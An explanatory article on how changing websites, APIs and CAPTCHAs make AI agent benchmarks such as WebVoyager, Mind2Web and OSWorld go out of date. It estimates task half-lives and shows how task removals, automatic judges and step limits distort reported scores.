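# How changing websites, tools and APIs make AI agent evaluations go out of date

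## What is an agent evaluation, and why does its result age?

An AI agent is an AI model that acts in several steps, through a web browser, a computer or a set of software tools, to complete a task. An agent evaluation tests how well it does this. The tester gives the agent tasks, lets it act, and counts how many it completes. A benchmark is a published collection of such tasks, with rules for running and scoring them. Researchers use benchmark scores to compare agents, and companies use them when deciding whether an agent is ready for customers.

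Ordinary software tests mostly run on code that the tester controls, but agent tests often run on shopping sites, travel sites and online services that belong to someone else. The owners change these whenever they like, so a score from March may come from a version of a website that is no longer available in June.

### One task and its parts

*WebVoyager* (He, Yao and colleagues, 2024) contains 643 tasks on 15 real websites. One task is to find a hotel in Bali with air conditioning and free WiFi, from 1 to 4 January 2024. That request is the instruction. The starting state is a newly opened browser on the travel site Booking.com, with nobody logged in. The environment is everything the agent acts on: the site's pages, its calendar, the rooms available on the day of the test, and any adverts and pop-up windows that get in the way. The rules allow seven actions (click, type, scroll, wait, go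 back, jump to a search engine, give an answer) and at most 15 steps.

A checker then decides whether the agent succeeded. Here a person reviews the screenshots and actions and answers yes or no. As a cheaper substitute, He and colleagues also tried the AI model GPT-4V, which received the task, the agent's response and the last few screenshots. Its verdicts matched the human ones 85.3% of the time. The score is the share of tasks that get a yes, and their own agent scored 59.1%.

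An agent's closing message does not always show whether it completed its task. Anthropic's *Demystifying evals for AI agents*, a guide for engineers, gives the example of an agent that says it has booked a flight. The agent succeeds only if the reservation exists in the airline's database. The guide also treats "the agent" as the model working together with its harness, the software that feeds the model its inputs and carries out its actions.

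There is a compact way to write all this down, and it makes the ageing easy to see. Zhou, Xu and colleagues (2023), in *WebArena*, describe an environment as $\mathcal{E} = \langle \mathcal{S}, \mathcal{A}, \mathcal{O}, \mathcal{T} \rangle$. These are the states the websites can be in, the actions open to the agent, the observations it receives, and a transition function $\mathcal{T}: \mathcal{S} \times \mathcal{A} \to \mathcal{S}$ that gives the next state for every state and action. A reward function $r$ examines the actions and states of a run and returns success or failure. The code of the website defines $\mathcal{T}$. On a live site that code, and the data behind it, belong to a particular date $d$, so the score on $n$ tasks is really

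$$\text{score}(d) = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} r_i(\text{agent}, \mathcal{E}_d).$$

The site's operator can alter $\mathcal{E}_d$, which may change the score even if the agent and the instructions stay the same. The score also varies by chance, because the same model acts differently from run to run. Anthropic calculates that an agent that succeeds on 75% of attempts will pass three in a row only about 42% of the time, so a single failed rerun is weak evidence that anything has changed.

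### Live sites, copies and recordings

How much of $\mathcal{E}_d$ can change depends on where the test runs. A live benchmark, such as WebVoyager, keeps the instructions fixed but runs on real websites, which their owners can change. He et al. chose live sites because, they argued, a useful agent has to cope with adverts, pop-ups and constant updates anyway. However, *WebAnything* (2026) notes that live sites make it hard to set the starting state, repeat a run and keep the agent's actions from having real effects.

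A self-hosted copy of a site keeps the software and data fixed while still responding to whatever the agent tries. Zhou and colleagues built a working shop, a discussion forum, a code-hosting site and a shop-management system from open-source software, filled them with data from real sites, and wrote scripts that reset everything to the same initial state. They did this largely to allow fair comparisons over time, because content changes and CAPTCHAs (puzzles that websites use to block automated visitors) make such comparisons unfair on the live web. Running the server also lets the checker look in the site's database to see whether an order or a post exists.

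A recorded snapshot preserves only the pages and network responses that someone captured. An early example, *Mind2Web* (Deng, Gu and colleagues, 2023), saved pages and network traffic from 137 websites, along with the actions of people who completed 2,350 tasks on them. The agent had to predict each next action. *WARC-Bench* (Srivastava, Li and colleagues, 2025) gives the agent more freedom by replaying web archive files in a browser, where it can click around. A short program then checks the end result, for instance whether a slider on the page is set to 4. If the agent needs a page element that the recording lacks, the replay server shows an error.

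Testers can do the same for tools. An agent often works through an API, an interface that lets one program call another using named operations and parameters. The provider may change the API or take it offline. In *The Evolution of Tool Use in LLM Agents*, Xu, Li and colleagues (2026) describe StableToolBench, a benchmark that replays stored API responses so that the agent's results don't depend on the provider's reliability. Self-hosted copies, recordings and stored responses are all frozen environments, and they lose some realism. In *Emergence WebVoyager*, Akkil, Allaham and colleagues (2026) object that mock sites offer a narrow range of interface designs and that cached pages leave the agent little room to explore.

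### Three things that can expire

People speak of a benchmark "going stale" as if this were a single event. It is at least three, and they can come apart.

The Bali task expired after January 2024. No agent could complete it as written, because Booking.com does not take bookings for past dates. Akkil and colleagues found more than 75 WebVoyager tasks with fixed dates, and tasks can expire for other reasons too. *WebForge* (2026) cites a sample of Mind2Web tasks in which 12% expired within a year. But results from before a task expired can keep most of their value. If two agents both attempted the Bali search in December 2023 under the same rules, their results can still be compared fairly, and an agent that could find a room then can probably find one for next month.

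Agents' scores can stop being comparable even while every task remains possible. When a task's dates have passed, testers usually move them forward, but they do so in different ways. Akkil and colleagues mention one evaluation that added eight months to each original date and many others that give no details. The choice of date matters because some calendars make the agent click through the months one at a time. Booking a stay eight months away would then use about eight of the 15 steps that WebVoyager allows, while a stay next month would use one. If two agents are tested with different dates, both may serve their users well, but the gap between their scores no longer shows which is better.

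Akkil and colleagues replace the fixed dates with a template that sets arrival 20 days after the test and departure 24 days after it, so the stay is always about equally far in the future. The change also lengthens the stay from three nights to four. This probably doesn't affect the difficulty, but it shows how easily refreshing a task can alter it slightly.

People also use evaluation results to infer that an agent will work for users. Suppose a tester keeps a private copy of a booking site. The hotel search remains possible for as long as the copy runs, and any two agents tested on it can be compared fairly. Meanwhile, the real site introduces a new calendar that one of the agents cannot operate. That agent's score is still accurate for the copy, but it will mislead anyone who relies on it to deploy the agent. In *Beyond Component Testing*, Mirto, D'Agati and colleagues (2026) call this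 kind of failure evidence decay, meaning that a judgment that a system was acceptable stops being warranted after its surroundings change. It has received little study. Of the 262 papers they classified on validating agents and similar systems, 14 were mainly about whether evidence stays valid over time, compared with 105 mainly about the quality of the agent's behaviour.

An agent's score can fall even when its work stays the same. In a November 2026 experiment, Huang, Wang and colleagues (2026, *EverydayBench*) gave agents 77 everyday tasks on the live web, such as choosing a product or planning a trip. Their checker compares the agent's claims with the cited web pages as they stand on the day of scoring. They scored one saved set of outputs three times, and the mean fell from 68.98% to 63.01% after 20 days and 61.42% after 30. Repeated scoring of another set of outputs varied by less than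 one point, so changes to the web pages, including prices, review counts and available dates, must account for most of the fall.

They also ran three agents twice, 30 days apart, and scored the new answers promptly each time. The scores showed no systematic decline, and the ranking of the three agents stayed the same. On individual tasks, about one in eight of the pairwise orderings between agents did not hold, though some of these changes must be due to chance. So over one month the answers went out of date, but the agents' ability to produce answers did not clearly decline, and the comparison between agents mostly held. Three agents tested over one month are weak evidence about longer periods. *TimeWarp* (2026) points out that meaningful changes to websites usually unfold over long periods, and a month may include no major redesign.

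### Drift, launch defects and changes to the agent

Environment drift is any change that people other than the tester make to the environment after a test was written or run. Two other causes can change a score just as much.

Some tasks are faulty from the day of their release, before any website changes. One WebVoyager task tells the agent to "book" a hotel near the Louvre, although Akkil and colleagues observe that the agent was only meant to find one. An agent that stops before payment may therefore pass with one checker and fail with another. According to *Fara-1.5* (2026), the checker for WebTailBench, another set of live tasks, penalised agents that stopped at the customer-details page, even when going further would have required them to invent personal data.

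The clearest cases of faulty tasks and checkers come from frozen environments, where drift is impossible. On Mind2Web's saved pages, *ScribeAgent* (2024) found that the checker accepted only the outermost element of a button or link, and marked the agent wrong for selecting an inner element that did the same thing. Anthropic reports that some tasks in Terminal-Bench, a benchmark of command-line work, required a script without specifying where to save it, while the checker looked in one particular place. WebArena's sites are self-hosted, but it still needed a corrected release, WebArena-Verified, with audited tasks and reference answers. *Step-level Optimization for Efficient Computer-use Agents* (2026) uses this release in place of the original.

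It seems more useful to group lapsed dates with drift than with defects. The Bali task worked while its dates lay ahead, and it would work again on a copy of Booking.com with the clock set back. One could still call the fixed dates a defect, since they were written into the task and Booking.com did nothing to break it. Testers often repair both kinds of fault in one pass. *Fara-1.5* refreshed 270 WebTailBench tasks to update old dates and clear up ambiguous wording, so that total cannot be used to measure drift.

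The agent may change as well. Its developer can replace the model, rewrite the harness or alter a default setting, all under the same product name. Huang and colleagues ran one model, GPT-5.6 Luna, in several harnesses. At medium effort, it passed 22.08% of tasks in Goose and 12.99% in Qwen Code. They also ran another model, GPT-6 Sol, in a single harness and varied only the effort setting. Its pass rate rose from 29.87% at the lowest level to 45.45% at the highest. Both gaps are wider than the fall they measured when they rescored month-old outputs. The comparison is rough because the gaps are in pass rates and the fall is in mean scores, but it shows that a lower score next month is not enough to conclude that the website changed.

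To separate the causes, a tester has to keep some of them constant. Huang and colleagues rescored saved outputs, which keeps the agent's work the same while the web changes. *RMSWeb* (2026) has a policy of running every agent within the same period, so the site is nearly the same for all of them. Differences between agents are then meaningful even if the absolute scores drift later. If a competent person follows the instruction in the original environment and still fails the checker, the task has a launch defect.

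### Why road simulators age differently

Simulators for testing automated cars also go out of date, but only in part. A car travelling at speed $v$ needs a braking distance of about $v^2 / (2\mu g)$, where $\mu$ is the friction between tyre and road and $g$ is the acceleration due to gravity. With $\mu$ at 0.7, a reasonable figure for dry asphalt, the braking distance from 30 miles per hour is 13 metres. In September 2023 Wales lowered the default speed limit on most streets in built-up areas from 30 to 20. A driving system tested under the old limit then needed new map data and a new rule, and perhaps new tests of how it behaves among slower traffic. The braking formula still applied, and gives about 6 metres at the new speed. Roadworks and redrawn junctions also make a simulated town out of date without changing the formula.

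Changing surroundings are thus not unique to software agents, and Mirto and colleagues say that vehicles, industrial plant and other computer-controlled machines face them too. They think agents differ in depending on interfaces that have no formally specified meaning and can change silently. No physical property like friction governs how a booking site behaves. The standards for web pages are fairly stable, but the operator decides what happens after a click on "Reserve". The operator can put a login page in front of the search, replace the calendar or add a confirmation step overnight, which changes $\mathcal{T}$ itself in the notation above. The operator can also treat agents differently from people, whereas a road's grip doesn't depend on who is driving. Amazon and the Cambridge Dictionary, both among the WebVoyager sites, now intermittently show CAPTCHAs to suspected automated visitors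 or refuse them access. Akkil and colleagues expect such restrictions to increase as web agents become more common.

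## How do tasks on live websites break, and how quickly?

Site owners can also break a test without blocking agents. Many of the best-documented cases come from OSWorld, a benchmark that the XLANG Lab at the University of Hong Kong released in April 2024. It gives an agent a virtual machine (a simulated computer) running Ubuntu Linux and sets it everyday jobs, such as adding page numbers to a document. The machine and its programs stay the same from run to run, but some tasks send the agent to live websites. XLANG Lab's *Introducing OSWorld-Verified* (2025) lists what went wrong in the 15 months after OSWorld's release.

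### Removed features and lapsed dates

One OSWorld task depended on exporting results from speedtest.net, a site that measures internet speed, as a CSV file (a plain-text table). The site later removed the export feature, so agents can no longer download the file.

About 8% of OSWorld's tasks are impossible by design, according to Epoch AI, a research group that audited the benchmark, and an agent passes them by stating that they can't be done. If a website removes an export feature that an ordinary task depends on, that task becomes impossible too, but its checker still requires the exported file. An agent that correctly reports the missing feature would then fail.

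Dates can break a task even when the website stays the same. Fixed dates, like those in WebVoyager, eventually pass, and *Back to Basics* (2026) had to move 64 dated booking and flight tasks forward by three years. OSWorld's designers avoided some of this trouble by using relative dates such as "next weekend", which don't expire. However, the checker has to calculate which days they refer to, and the room or campsite still has to be available. XLANG Lab extended the booking periods in such tasks from four months to eight or more, and replaced one reservation, at Albion Basin, because the venue was unavailable.

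### Checkers that no longer recognise success

Some website changes break a task's checker without changing the agent's job. One OSWorld task is to find the cheapest hotel in New York City for two adults next weekend. Epoch AI found that the task's checker locates items on the TripAdvisor page by their absolute XPaths, which are addresses made of positions, such as the second box inside the fourth box of the page. If TripAdvisor adds a banner above the results, the fourth box becomes the fifth, and the checker finds the wrong item or nothing, even when the agent has brought up the right list of hotels.

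XLANG Lab repaired several checkers by having them read the page's URL instead of its structure. A URL often records what the user has selected, such as the pick-up date in a car search, and it usually stays the same when the layout changes. Pan, Kong and colleagues (2024) preferred URLs for the same reason in *WebCanvas*, a system for testing agents on live sites. But URLs change too. Apple changed the parameters in the URL of its product comparison page, which broke an OSWorld checker that relied on them.

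Xue, Qi and colleagues (2025) conclude in *An Illusion of Progress?* that any strict rule about URLs or page elements is sensitive to website updates. They instead use an AI judge that examines screenshots of the agent's work. This judge doesn't depend on where a box sits in the page's code, but it agreed with human reviewers only about 85% of the time, so it introduces errors unrelated to website changes.

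### Answers that go out of date

A task's correct answer can change even if the page doesn't and the task is still possible. This matters most for benchmarks that store a reference answer, such as WebRetriever, which has 1,550 tasks on 800 live websites. Many of these sites are statistical portals, rankings and company filings, and the agent has to find a value on the site and report it.

*WebFovea* (Han, 2026) describes an agent that came second in a competition based on this benchmark. Han developed it on 100 public tasks and sorted them by the agent's best result on each in any run. It answered about 55 correctly. In 13 cases the reference answer no longer matched the live site or used a different definition of the quantity. Another 16 sites could not be reached from Han's network. Han attributes about seven failures to the agent's own shortcomings and another six to obstacles such as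 image CAPTCHAs and controls it could not operate. The categories overlap slightly, and because Han built the agent, an independent reader might have blamed it more often. Even so, problems with reference answers and unreachable sites seem to have caused more failures than the agent's own mistakes did.

The 13 reference answers are not all cases of drift. One example concerns global warming potential, a measure of how much heat a gas traps compared with carbon dioxide. The figure depends on whether one counts over 20 years or 100, so if the instruction doesn't say which, the task was ambiguous from the start. Drift happens later, for example when the site's owner updates a statistic. Han suggests storing a dated screenshot with every reference answer, which would let later testers distinguish original defects from drift and see how old each answer was. Without those dates, they can't convert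 13 in 100 into a yearly rate.

### Sites that turn agents away

Han's 16 unreachable sites may have worked for someone on a different network. Unlike the other causes, such as a deleted feature, a block can affect some visitors and not others.

Among the websites used in OSWorld tasks, the game shop Steam refused connections from some internet addresses, NBA.com restricted access by country, and the car-hire site Budget.com added a CAPTCHA at some point after the task was written. XLANG Lab routed some tasks through proxies (intermediary servers with other addresses). It looked for substitutes for heavily protected sites, and replaced the ticket seller SeatGeek with Ticketek.

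Whether a site blocks an agent can depend on small details of the tester's set-up. A browser sends each site a line of text, called the user agent, that identifies the type of browser. In *RMSWeb*, a custom user agent imitating desktop Chrome triggered the Cambridge Dictionary's defences, so the 43 tasks on that site had to be run separately without it. *Back to Basics* removed 20 of the 300 tasks in another live benchmark, Online-Mind2Web, because nine sites blocked its network. Across two runs, Kaggle and Uniqlo blocked the agent both times, while phys.org blocked it only once. Blocking also became more frequent as more requests came from one address, so running a large test can itself cause some of the blocking.

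The environment $\mathcal{E}_d$ from the first section needs a second subscript for the tester's network and browser, because two laboratories testing the same agent on the same day can find that different tasks are possible.

A blocked task may not show up as blocked in the results. An early version of Han's agent answered from memory after encountering a CAPTCHA. If an answer like this is correct, a checker that reads only the final answer will record a success even though the agent never entered the site.

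### OSWorld's 300 reported faults

XLANG Lab spent more than 400 working hours on four rounds of checks before releasing its benchmark in April 2024, and hundreds more on maintenance afterwards. Outside groups still found around 300 problems. Much of the feedback came from organisations running the benchmark on their own agents, including OpenAI, Anthropic, ByteDance and Moonshot AI. A team of about ten people took about two months to sort the feedback, check it and fix the problems. If they worked full time, that is roughly eight times the effort of the pre-release checks.

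The reports had been slow to arrive partly because, as XLANG Lab observed, most people who found a fault had no motive to report it. Some repaired their own copies of the benchmark, and some changed tasks in ways that raised their scores. By 2025, different groups were running different versions of the benchmark under the same name.

The corrected edition, OSWorld-Verified, appeared on 28 July 2025. XLANG Lab called it an "in-place upgrade", meaning that the new tasks replaced the old ones at the same address. The team said it had mainly changed the checkers and had reworded instructions only when absolutely necessary, to keep scores continuous. But Epoch AI says the release updated most of the instructions as well as the checkers. It also found that about 10% of the instructions had changed again since July. Most people left out "Verified" and kept calling the benchmark OSWorld, whichever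 edition they had used.

Only some of the faults were drift. The table gives examples from both accounts.

| Fault | What fails | Cause |
|---|---|---|
| speedtest.net deletes its CSV export | The task itself | Drift |
| Apple changes the URL of its comparison page | The checker | Drift |
| Budget.com introduces a CAPTCHA | Access to the site | Drift |
| The stored answer to a calculation is 24.93, but the correct value is 25.27 | The checker | Launch defect |
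| A task to customise the background of the code editor VS Code counts as impossible, though an extension can do it | The checker | Launch defect |
| The set-up script presses the down key eight times before the document has finished loading | The starting state | Launch defect |

The announcement gives no totals for these categories, but Epoch AI's audit allows an estimate. One of its two authors examined all 361 tasks that testers normally run, and the other reviewed a random sample of the verdicts. About 10% of the tasks, or roughly 36, depended on live internet data. Even if all of them had broken, and a few had drawn several complaints each, they could hardly account for most of the 300 reports. Most reports were probably about launch defects and technical faults in the set-up. The estimate is rough because Epoch AI counted after the repair, which may have removed some live tasks.

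Launch defects also outlasted the repair. Epoch AI judged that about 10% of the tasks still had errors serious enough to make them invalid, most of them wrong answers, badly calibrated checkers or hopelessly unclear instructions. One checker required a car-hire search to specify noon for pick-up and return, although the instruction gave only the days. (This 10% is separate from the 10% that use live data and the 10% with newly changed instructions. The groups may overlap, so adding them up would be a mistake.)

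OSWorld's 300 faults therefore can't be used to measure how fast websites break tasks. To measure that, someone has to recheck tasks that definitely worked on a known date.

### What happened to Mind2Web's tasks

Mind2Web comes close to meeting that need. Deng and colleagues published it in June 2023, and all of its tasks were possible at the start because people had completed each one on the real websites. Xue and colleagues later checked whether a random sample of 650 tasks still worked. In April 2025, they reported that 47% were invalid or had "outdated ground-truth trajectories". The margin of sampling error is about four percentage points either way.

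Xue and colleagues call a task invalid when nobody can carry it out any longer because the site has removed a feature, changed its structure or let the content lapse. A ground-truth trajectory is the recorded series of exact clicks and entries that the original person made, and it goes out of date much more easily than the task itself.

Pan and colleagues show why with the task of finding top-rated upcoming adventure films on the review site Rotten Tomatoes. One person might start at the homepage, choose the adventure genre and then sort the list. Another might arrive from a search engine and sort before filtering. Suppose the recording contains the first path, and the site then moves its genre filter into a menu. The recorded click would fail, but a person would open the menu and find the filter, and a capable agent should do the same.

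Whether the task counts as broken depends on how the tester uses it. It is useless if a checker compares each of the agent's steps on the live site with the recording, but it still works if the checker examines only the final list of films. Even the old path still works on Mind2Web's saved pages, which have not changed. The 47% is therefore best read as an upper limit on the share of tasks that had become impossible, leaving aside sites with strong bot protection, which Xue and colleagues treated separately. They did not report how many of the tasks in the 47% were impossible.

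An earlier check suggests that the share of tasks that had become impossible was much smaller. About a year after Mind2Web's release, Pan and colleagues examined 780 of its tasks and found that 96 (12%) had expired completely. They discarded another 142, more than had expired, because the instructions were ambiguous or because they could not define the steps that any solution must include. During three months of later upkeep on the tasks they kept, changed paths again outnumbered expired tasks, by 11 to 7.

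*WebForge* quotes this result alongside that of Xue and colleagues. Most of the difference between the two probably comes from what each team counted, rather than from tasks failing much faster in the second year. Before they began, Pan and colleagues left out every task that mentioned a specific date or time, and these were the tasks most certain to fail. They also didn't count a task as expired merely because its path had changed.

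### A half-life for tasks

A simple model makes such figures easier to compare. Suppose that every working task has the same small chance of breaking on any given day, however old it is. The share of tasks that still work then falls in proportion to itself, $dS/dt = -rS$, and the solution is

$$S(t) = e^{-rt}.$$

Here $t$ is the time in years since all the tasks worked, $S(t)$ is the share still working, and $r$ is the breakage rate per year. The half-life $h$ is the time after which half the tasks have gone. Setting $e^{-rh} = \tfrac{1}{2}$ gives

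$$h = \frac{\ln 2}{r} \approx \frac{0.693}{r}.$$

For Mind2Web, June 2023 to April 2025 is 22 months, or about 1.8 years, and 53% of the sample survived. Hence

$$r = \frac{-\ln 0.53}{1.8} \approx 0.35 \text{ per year}, \qquad h \approx 2.0 \text{ years}.$$

These are publication dates. People recorded the tasks some time before the first paper appeared, and Xue and colleagues checked them before the second did. If the true interval was between 1.5 and 2.2 years, the half-life is between 1.6 and 2.4 years, so uncertainty about the dates changes the estimate only moderately.

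The definition of "broken" matters more. Pan and colleagues found that 12% of tasks had expired after one year, which implies a rate of 0.13 a year and a half-life of more than five years. At that rate, about 21% of the tasks would have expired by April 2025, less than half the share that Xue and colleagues reported. Mind2Web's tasks last roughly two years with their recorded paths intact. Undated tasks that only have to remain possible seem to last two or three times as long.

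A third estimate comes from *Online-Mind2Web*, the benchmark that Xue and colleagues built after their check. It has 300 tasks, of which only 167 are unaltered originals from Mind2Web. The benchmark's public log shows that the maintainers replaced 36 tasks on 3 November 2025 because they were no longer valid or because the sites had CAPTCHAs. By 2 January 2026 they had replaced ten more, bringing the total to 46 tasks, or 15%, in the nine months since April 2025. This implies a half-life of about three years. The maintainers were responding to user complaints, so other tasks had probably broken without being reported. However, some of the 46 may have been blocked only for certain testers.

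### Why the rate isn't constant

Some tasks are more fragile than others, but the formula assumes they are all equally fragile. A question about a historical fact on an encyclopedia page may last for decades, while a search for concert tickets may break within months. The *Online-Mind2Web* log has a small example of this difference. Its maintainers updated six tasks in early April 2025, and three of those six were among the 36 they had to replace in November. If the November replacements had been random, we would expect them to include fewer than one of the six.

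When fragile tasks break first, the ones that remain are sturdier than average and the overall rate slows down. Imagine a benchmark in which half the tasks break at a rate of 1.0 per year and the other half at 0.06:

$$S(t) = 0.5\,e^{-t} + 0.5\,e^{-0.06t}.$$

A hypothetical benchmark could have 53% of its tasks left after 1.8 years, as Mind2Web did, and 37% after five years. A constant loss rate of 0.35 per year would also leave 53% after 1.8 years, but only 17% after five. A single check therefore can't distinguish a constant rate from a falling one, and it would be unwise to use the two-year half-life to predict much beyond the two years it came from.

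Tasks also break in batches. A redesign can disable every task on a site at once, and a task with a fixed date stops working after that date. The formula smooths these jumps into a curve, which is reasonable if the tasks are spread over many sites but less so for WebVoyager, which has only 15 sites. *RMSWeb* kept 588 of WebVoyager's tasks, and 43 of those (7%) are on the Cambridge Dictionary site, so they could all break in a day if its operator blocked agents. *Online-Mind2Web*, which has 136 sites, lost the same proportion of its tasks when nine operators blocked agents.

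### How this compares with the loss of web pages

People have studied how web pages disappear for far longer than how agent tasks break, and some of the half-lives look similar. *Some URLs Are Immortal, Most Are Ephemeral* (Garg, Alam and colleagues, 2024) sampled 27.3 million web addresses that the Internet Archive's Wayback Machine first archived between 1996 and 2021, and tested them in 2023. Only 35.3% still led to a live page. Among the dead addresses with a usable history, the half-life was about two years. *Investigating the Change of Web Pages' Titles Over Time* (2009) summarises an older study by Koehler, which also found a half-life of about two years for random pages.

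The agreement with Mind2Web is probably a coincidence, because figures for link loss vary widely with the sample. Garg and colleagues calculated their half-life only from addresses that were already dead, which leaves out long-lived pages and makes the result too short for the web as a whole. The Pew Research Center found that 38% of pages that existed in 2013 were gone ten years later, which implies a half-life of more than 14 years by the formula above. *The Availability and Persistence of Web References in D-Lib Magazine* reports a half-life of ten years for addresses cited in one online journal, whose authors presumably chose sources they expected to last.

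How long a page lasts also depends heavily on where it is in the site. Garg and colleagues found that front pages had a half-life of nine years, compared with one year for deeper pages. Agent tasks ought to outlast the individual pages they pass through, because an agent can usually start from the front page and look for whatever has moved. But the filters, forms and listings that a task needs are deeper in the site, where things change faster.

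Link studies support the suspicion that breakage slows with age. More than half of the dead deep pages had disappeared within a year, but 4% had lasted over ten years. At a constant rate with a half-life of one year, only about 0.1% would have lasted that long. Losses among Koehler's random pages also levelled off after four years, when about two-thirds had gone. The journal references are an exception, because a nearly steady 5% of the original number disappeared each year.

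However, a link survey can miss most of the faults described above, because it typically checks whether the server returns a page or an error code. Internet Archive's *Gone but Not Forgotten* (2026), which compares several of these surveys, relied on such codes and did not inspect what the pages contained. Speedtest.net passes that test, and so does a hotel page with new prices. Mind2Web's websites mostly belong to well-known businesses that are unlikely to vanish but keep changing their sites, and those changes break the tasks.

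## How do broken and altered tasks distort reported scores?

An agent's score is its successes divided by the number of tasks, and changes to websites can affect both numbers. A task that becomes impossible still counts in the total but can no longer add a success, so the score falls. If a tenth of a benchmark's tasks have become impossible, an agent that completes 90% of the working tasks scores 81%, and one that completes 80% scores 72%. If both attempted the same tasks, the better agent still scores higher, but its lead shrinks from ten percentage points to nine.

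Repairing broken tasks often raises scores. Dropping a task raises an agent's score if the agent would have done worse on it than on the others, and developers usually suspect a task is broken because an agent failed it. Rewording a task so that more answers qualify also raises the score.

An outdated reference answer can raise or lower an agent's score. Skyvern, a company that makes a browser agent, mentions a WebVoyager task about when Apple will release its Vision Pro headset, which is already out. An agent that checks apple.com and reports that the headset is out may fail against the old answer, while one that recites the launch date from memory may pass.

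### What developers did with WebVoyager's tasks

According to Akkil and colleagues, WebVoyager's creators did not maintain its 643 tasks, so developers had to make their own repairs once the fixed dates in more than 75 tasks had passed. *Agent-E* (2024), which comes from the same company as the audit by Akkil and colleagues, added eight months to these dates and kept every task. Zunic, in *Browser Use = state of the art Web Agent*, moved the years forward by one and removed 55 tasks. Skyvern removed eight tasks and updated the dates in both the instructions and the reference answers.

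Some WebVoyager tasks had to be repaired, because without new dates for the 64 hotel and flight tasks that *Back to Basics* updated, an agent tested in 2025 could complete at most 579 of the 643 tasks, or 90%. In March 2026, a WebVoyager leaderboard run by the company Steel listed five systems above 90%, with the highest at 98.5%. A system can score that high only if tasks are altered, the list is shortened or the judge accepts wrong answers.

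The table below condenses Akkil and colleagues' comparison. They list Operator's task count and judge as unknown, but OpenAI's *CUA eval extra information* (2025) gives both. The last column shows the scores recalculated with every removed task counted as a failure.

| Agent | Tasks counted | Judge | Reported score | Score if removed tasks are failures |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wilbur | 643 | Automatic | 53% | 53% |
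| Agent-E | 643 | One person per task | 73.2% | 73% |
| Convergence | 640 | Automatic, then a full check by people | 82% | 82% |
| Skyvern 2.0 | 635 | Automatic | 85.8% | 85% |
| Operator | 608 | Automatic | 87% | 82% |
| Browser Use | 588 | Automatic, with failures rechecked by people | 89% | 81% |
| Project Mariner | Unknown | Three people per task | 83.5% | Unknown |

The ranking of Browser Use, Operator and Skyvern changes completely when their scores are recalculated, with Browser Use falling from first to last. The new order isn't reliable either, because Skyvern had made some of the tasks easier. One original task asked for a chocolate chip cookie recipe with a five-star rating, but Skyvern's version accepted 4.5 stars. Akkil and colleagues point out that a perfect rating is much harder to find and often requires going through several pages of results.

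### Which denominator is right?

Browser Use's 89% on 588 tasks is about 523 successes. (Zunic gives the number of tasks as 586, but 643 minus 55 is 588.) Its score on the full list of 643 tasks must be between about 81% (523 successes), if it would have failed all 55 removed tasks, and about 90% (578 successes), if it would have passed them all.

Removing a task is fair if no competent person could have completed it when the agent was tested, so each removal needs its own justification. The right denominator is 588 if all 55 removed tasks were impossible in this sense, 643 if none were, and somewhere in between if only some were. Akkil and colleagues concluded that many of the 55 were difficult but possible. If, for illustration, 30 were impossible and the agent would have failed the other 25, the right denominator would be 613 and the score would be about 85%.

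Zunic's examples show why each case needs checking. He says Apple does not show prices for certain products in the dataset, which is easy to confirm on the site. He also says there are no recipes for chocolate chip cookies, presumably meaning that none met the task's conditions. If this was the task that Skyvern reworded, one developer deleted it as impossible, another made it easier, and the auditors considered it difficult but fair.

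How much a removal changes the score depends on how the agent did on the removed tasks. Let $f$ be the share of tasks removed, and let $p_{\text{kept}}$ and $p_{\text{removed}}$ be the agent's success rates on the two groups. The score on the full list is

$$p_{\text{all}} = (1-f)\,p_{\text{kept}} + f\,p_{\text{removed}},$$

and rearranging gives the increase from removing tasks:

$$p_{\text{kept}} - p_{\text{all}} = f\,(p_{\text{kept}} - p_{\text{removed}}).$$

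Developers rarely publish $p_{\text{removed}}$, but *Back to Basics* reports it for one agent, which scored 60.3% on all 643 WebVoyager tasks and 69.2% on the 536 left after removals. Of the 107 removed tasks, 48 came from a list that earlier evaluations had treated as impossible, 43 were on the Cambridge Dictionary site, which blocked the testers' network, and 16 had outdated wording. The agent passed 17 of the 107, or 15.9%. With $f$ at 0.166, the formula gives $0.166 \times (69.2 - 15.9) \approx 8.9$ points, which matches the measured increase.

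Those 17 passes also show that treating every removed task as a failure can be too harsh. It would have given this agent 58% instead of the 60.3% it actually scored. (Some of the 17 may be mistakes by the automatic judge.)

The same agent attempted all 300 tasks in Online-Mind2Web. Removing 20 tasks on blocked sites raised its score from 25.7% to only 26.1%. These tasks were a smaller share of the total, and the scores imply that the agent had passed about four of them, which is close to its usual rate.

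*Back to Basics* chose which tasks to remove based on the website or the task's wording, never on whether an agent had solved it. This is a useful safeguard because a developer who starts from a list of failures will tend to find reasons to delete them. Browser Use later took a stricter approach with Online-Mind2Web, reporting results on all 300 tasks and noting that many companies first remove those they consider impossible. Keeping every task prevents removals that favour the developer, but the score then includes any tasks that really have become impossible.

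### Judges and running conditions

Even if every agent were tested on the same task list, the scores in the table would not be fully comparable. Akkil and colleagues cite work in which automatic judges for WebVoyager disagreed with people in 20–40% of cases, more often than He and colleagues had found with their own judge. Those errors may be larger than the differences between leading agents. Steel's leaderboard lists an agent called Notte at 86.2%, with a note that it scores only 79.0% when an AI model does the judging.

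Checking the automatic verdicts by hand should help, but the effect depends on which ones people check. Browser Use's staff reviewed the runs marked "failed" or "unknown" but not those marked as successes. Imagine 100 runs, of which 80 really succeeded. The judge wrongly fails eight of the successes and wrongly passes four of the failures, so the score is 76%, four points too low. If a person rechecks only the runs marked as failures, the eight successes are restored and the score becomes 84%, four points too high.

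Step limits also differed widely. He et al. allowed 15 steps per task, while OpenAI's default limit was 200. Browser Use's agent took an average of 36 steps on Google Flights and 33 on Booking.com. Harnesses may define a step somewhat differently, but many of those searches could hardly have finished within 15 steps. A higher score on the same instructions may therefore partly reflect a higher step limit.

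The location of a test can also affect its score. ESPN, one of the WebVoyager sites, may leave ice hockey off its home page for visitors from some countries, so an agent there has to search harder for the same information. Agent-E's testers worked from India, and most other evaluations did not disclose a location. Agent-E and Wilbur counted CAPTCHAs and server outages as failures, but most other evaluations didn't explain how they treated them.

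### Operator's two scores

The largest discrepancy is in the scores for Operator, OpenAI's browser agent. OpenAI's *Computer-Using Agent* (2025) reported a WebVoyager score of 87%, though it described most of the tasks as relatively simple. Akkil and colleagues tested Operator on their revised benchmark, Emergence WebVoyager, where it scored 68.6%. Operator's success rate was 100% on Apple's site but only 35% on Booking.com.

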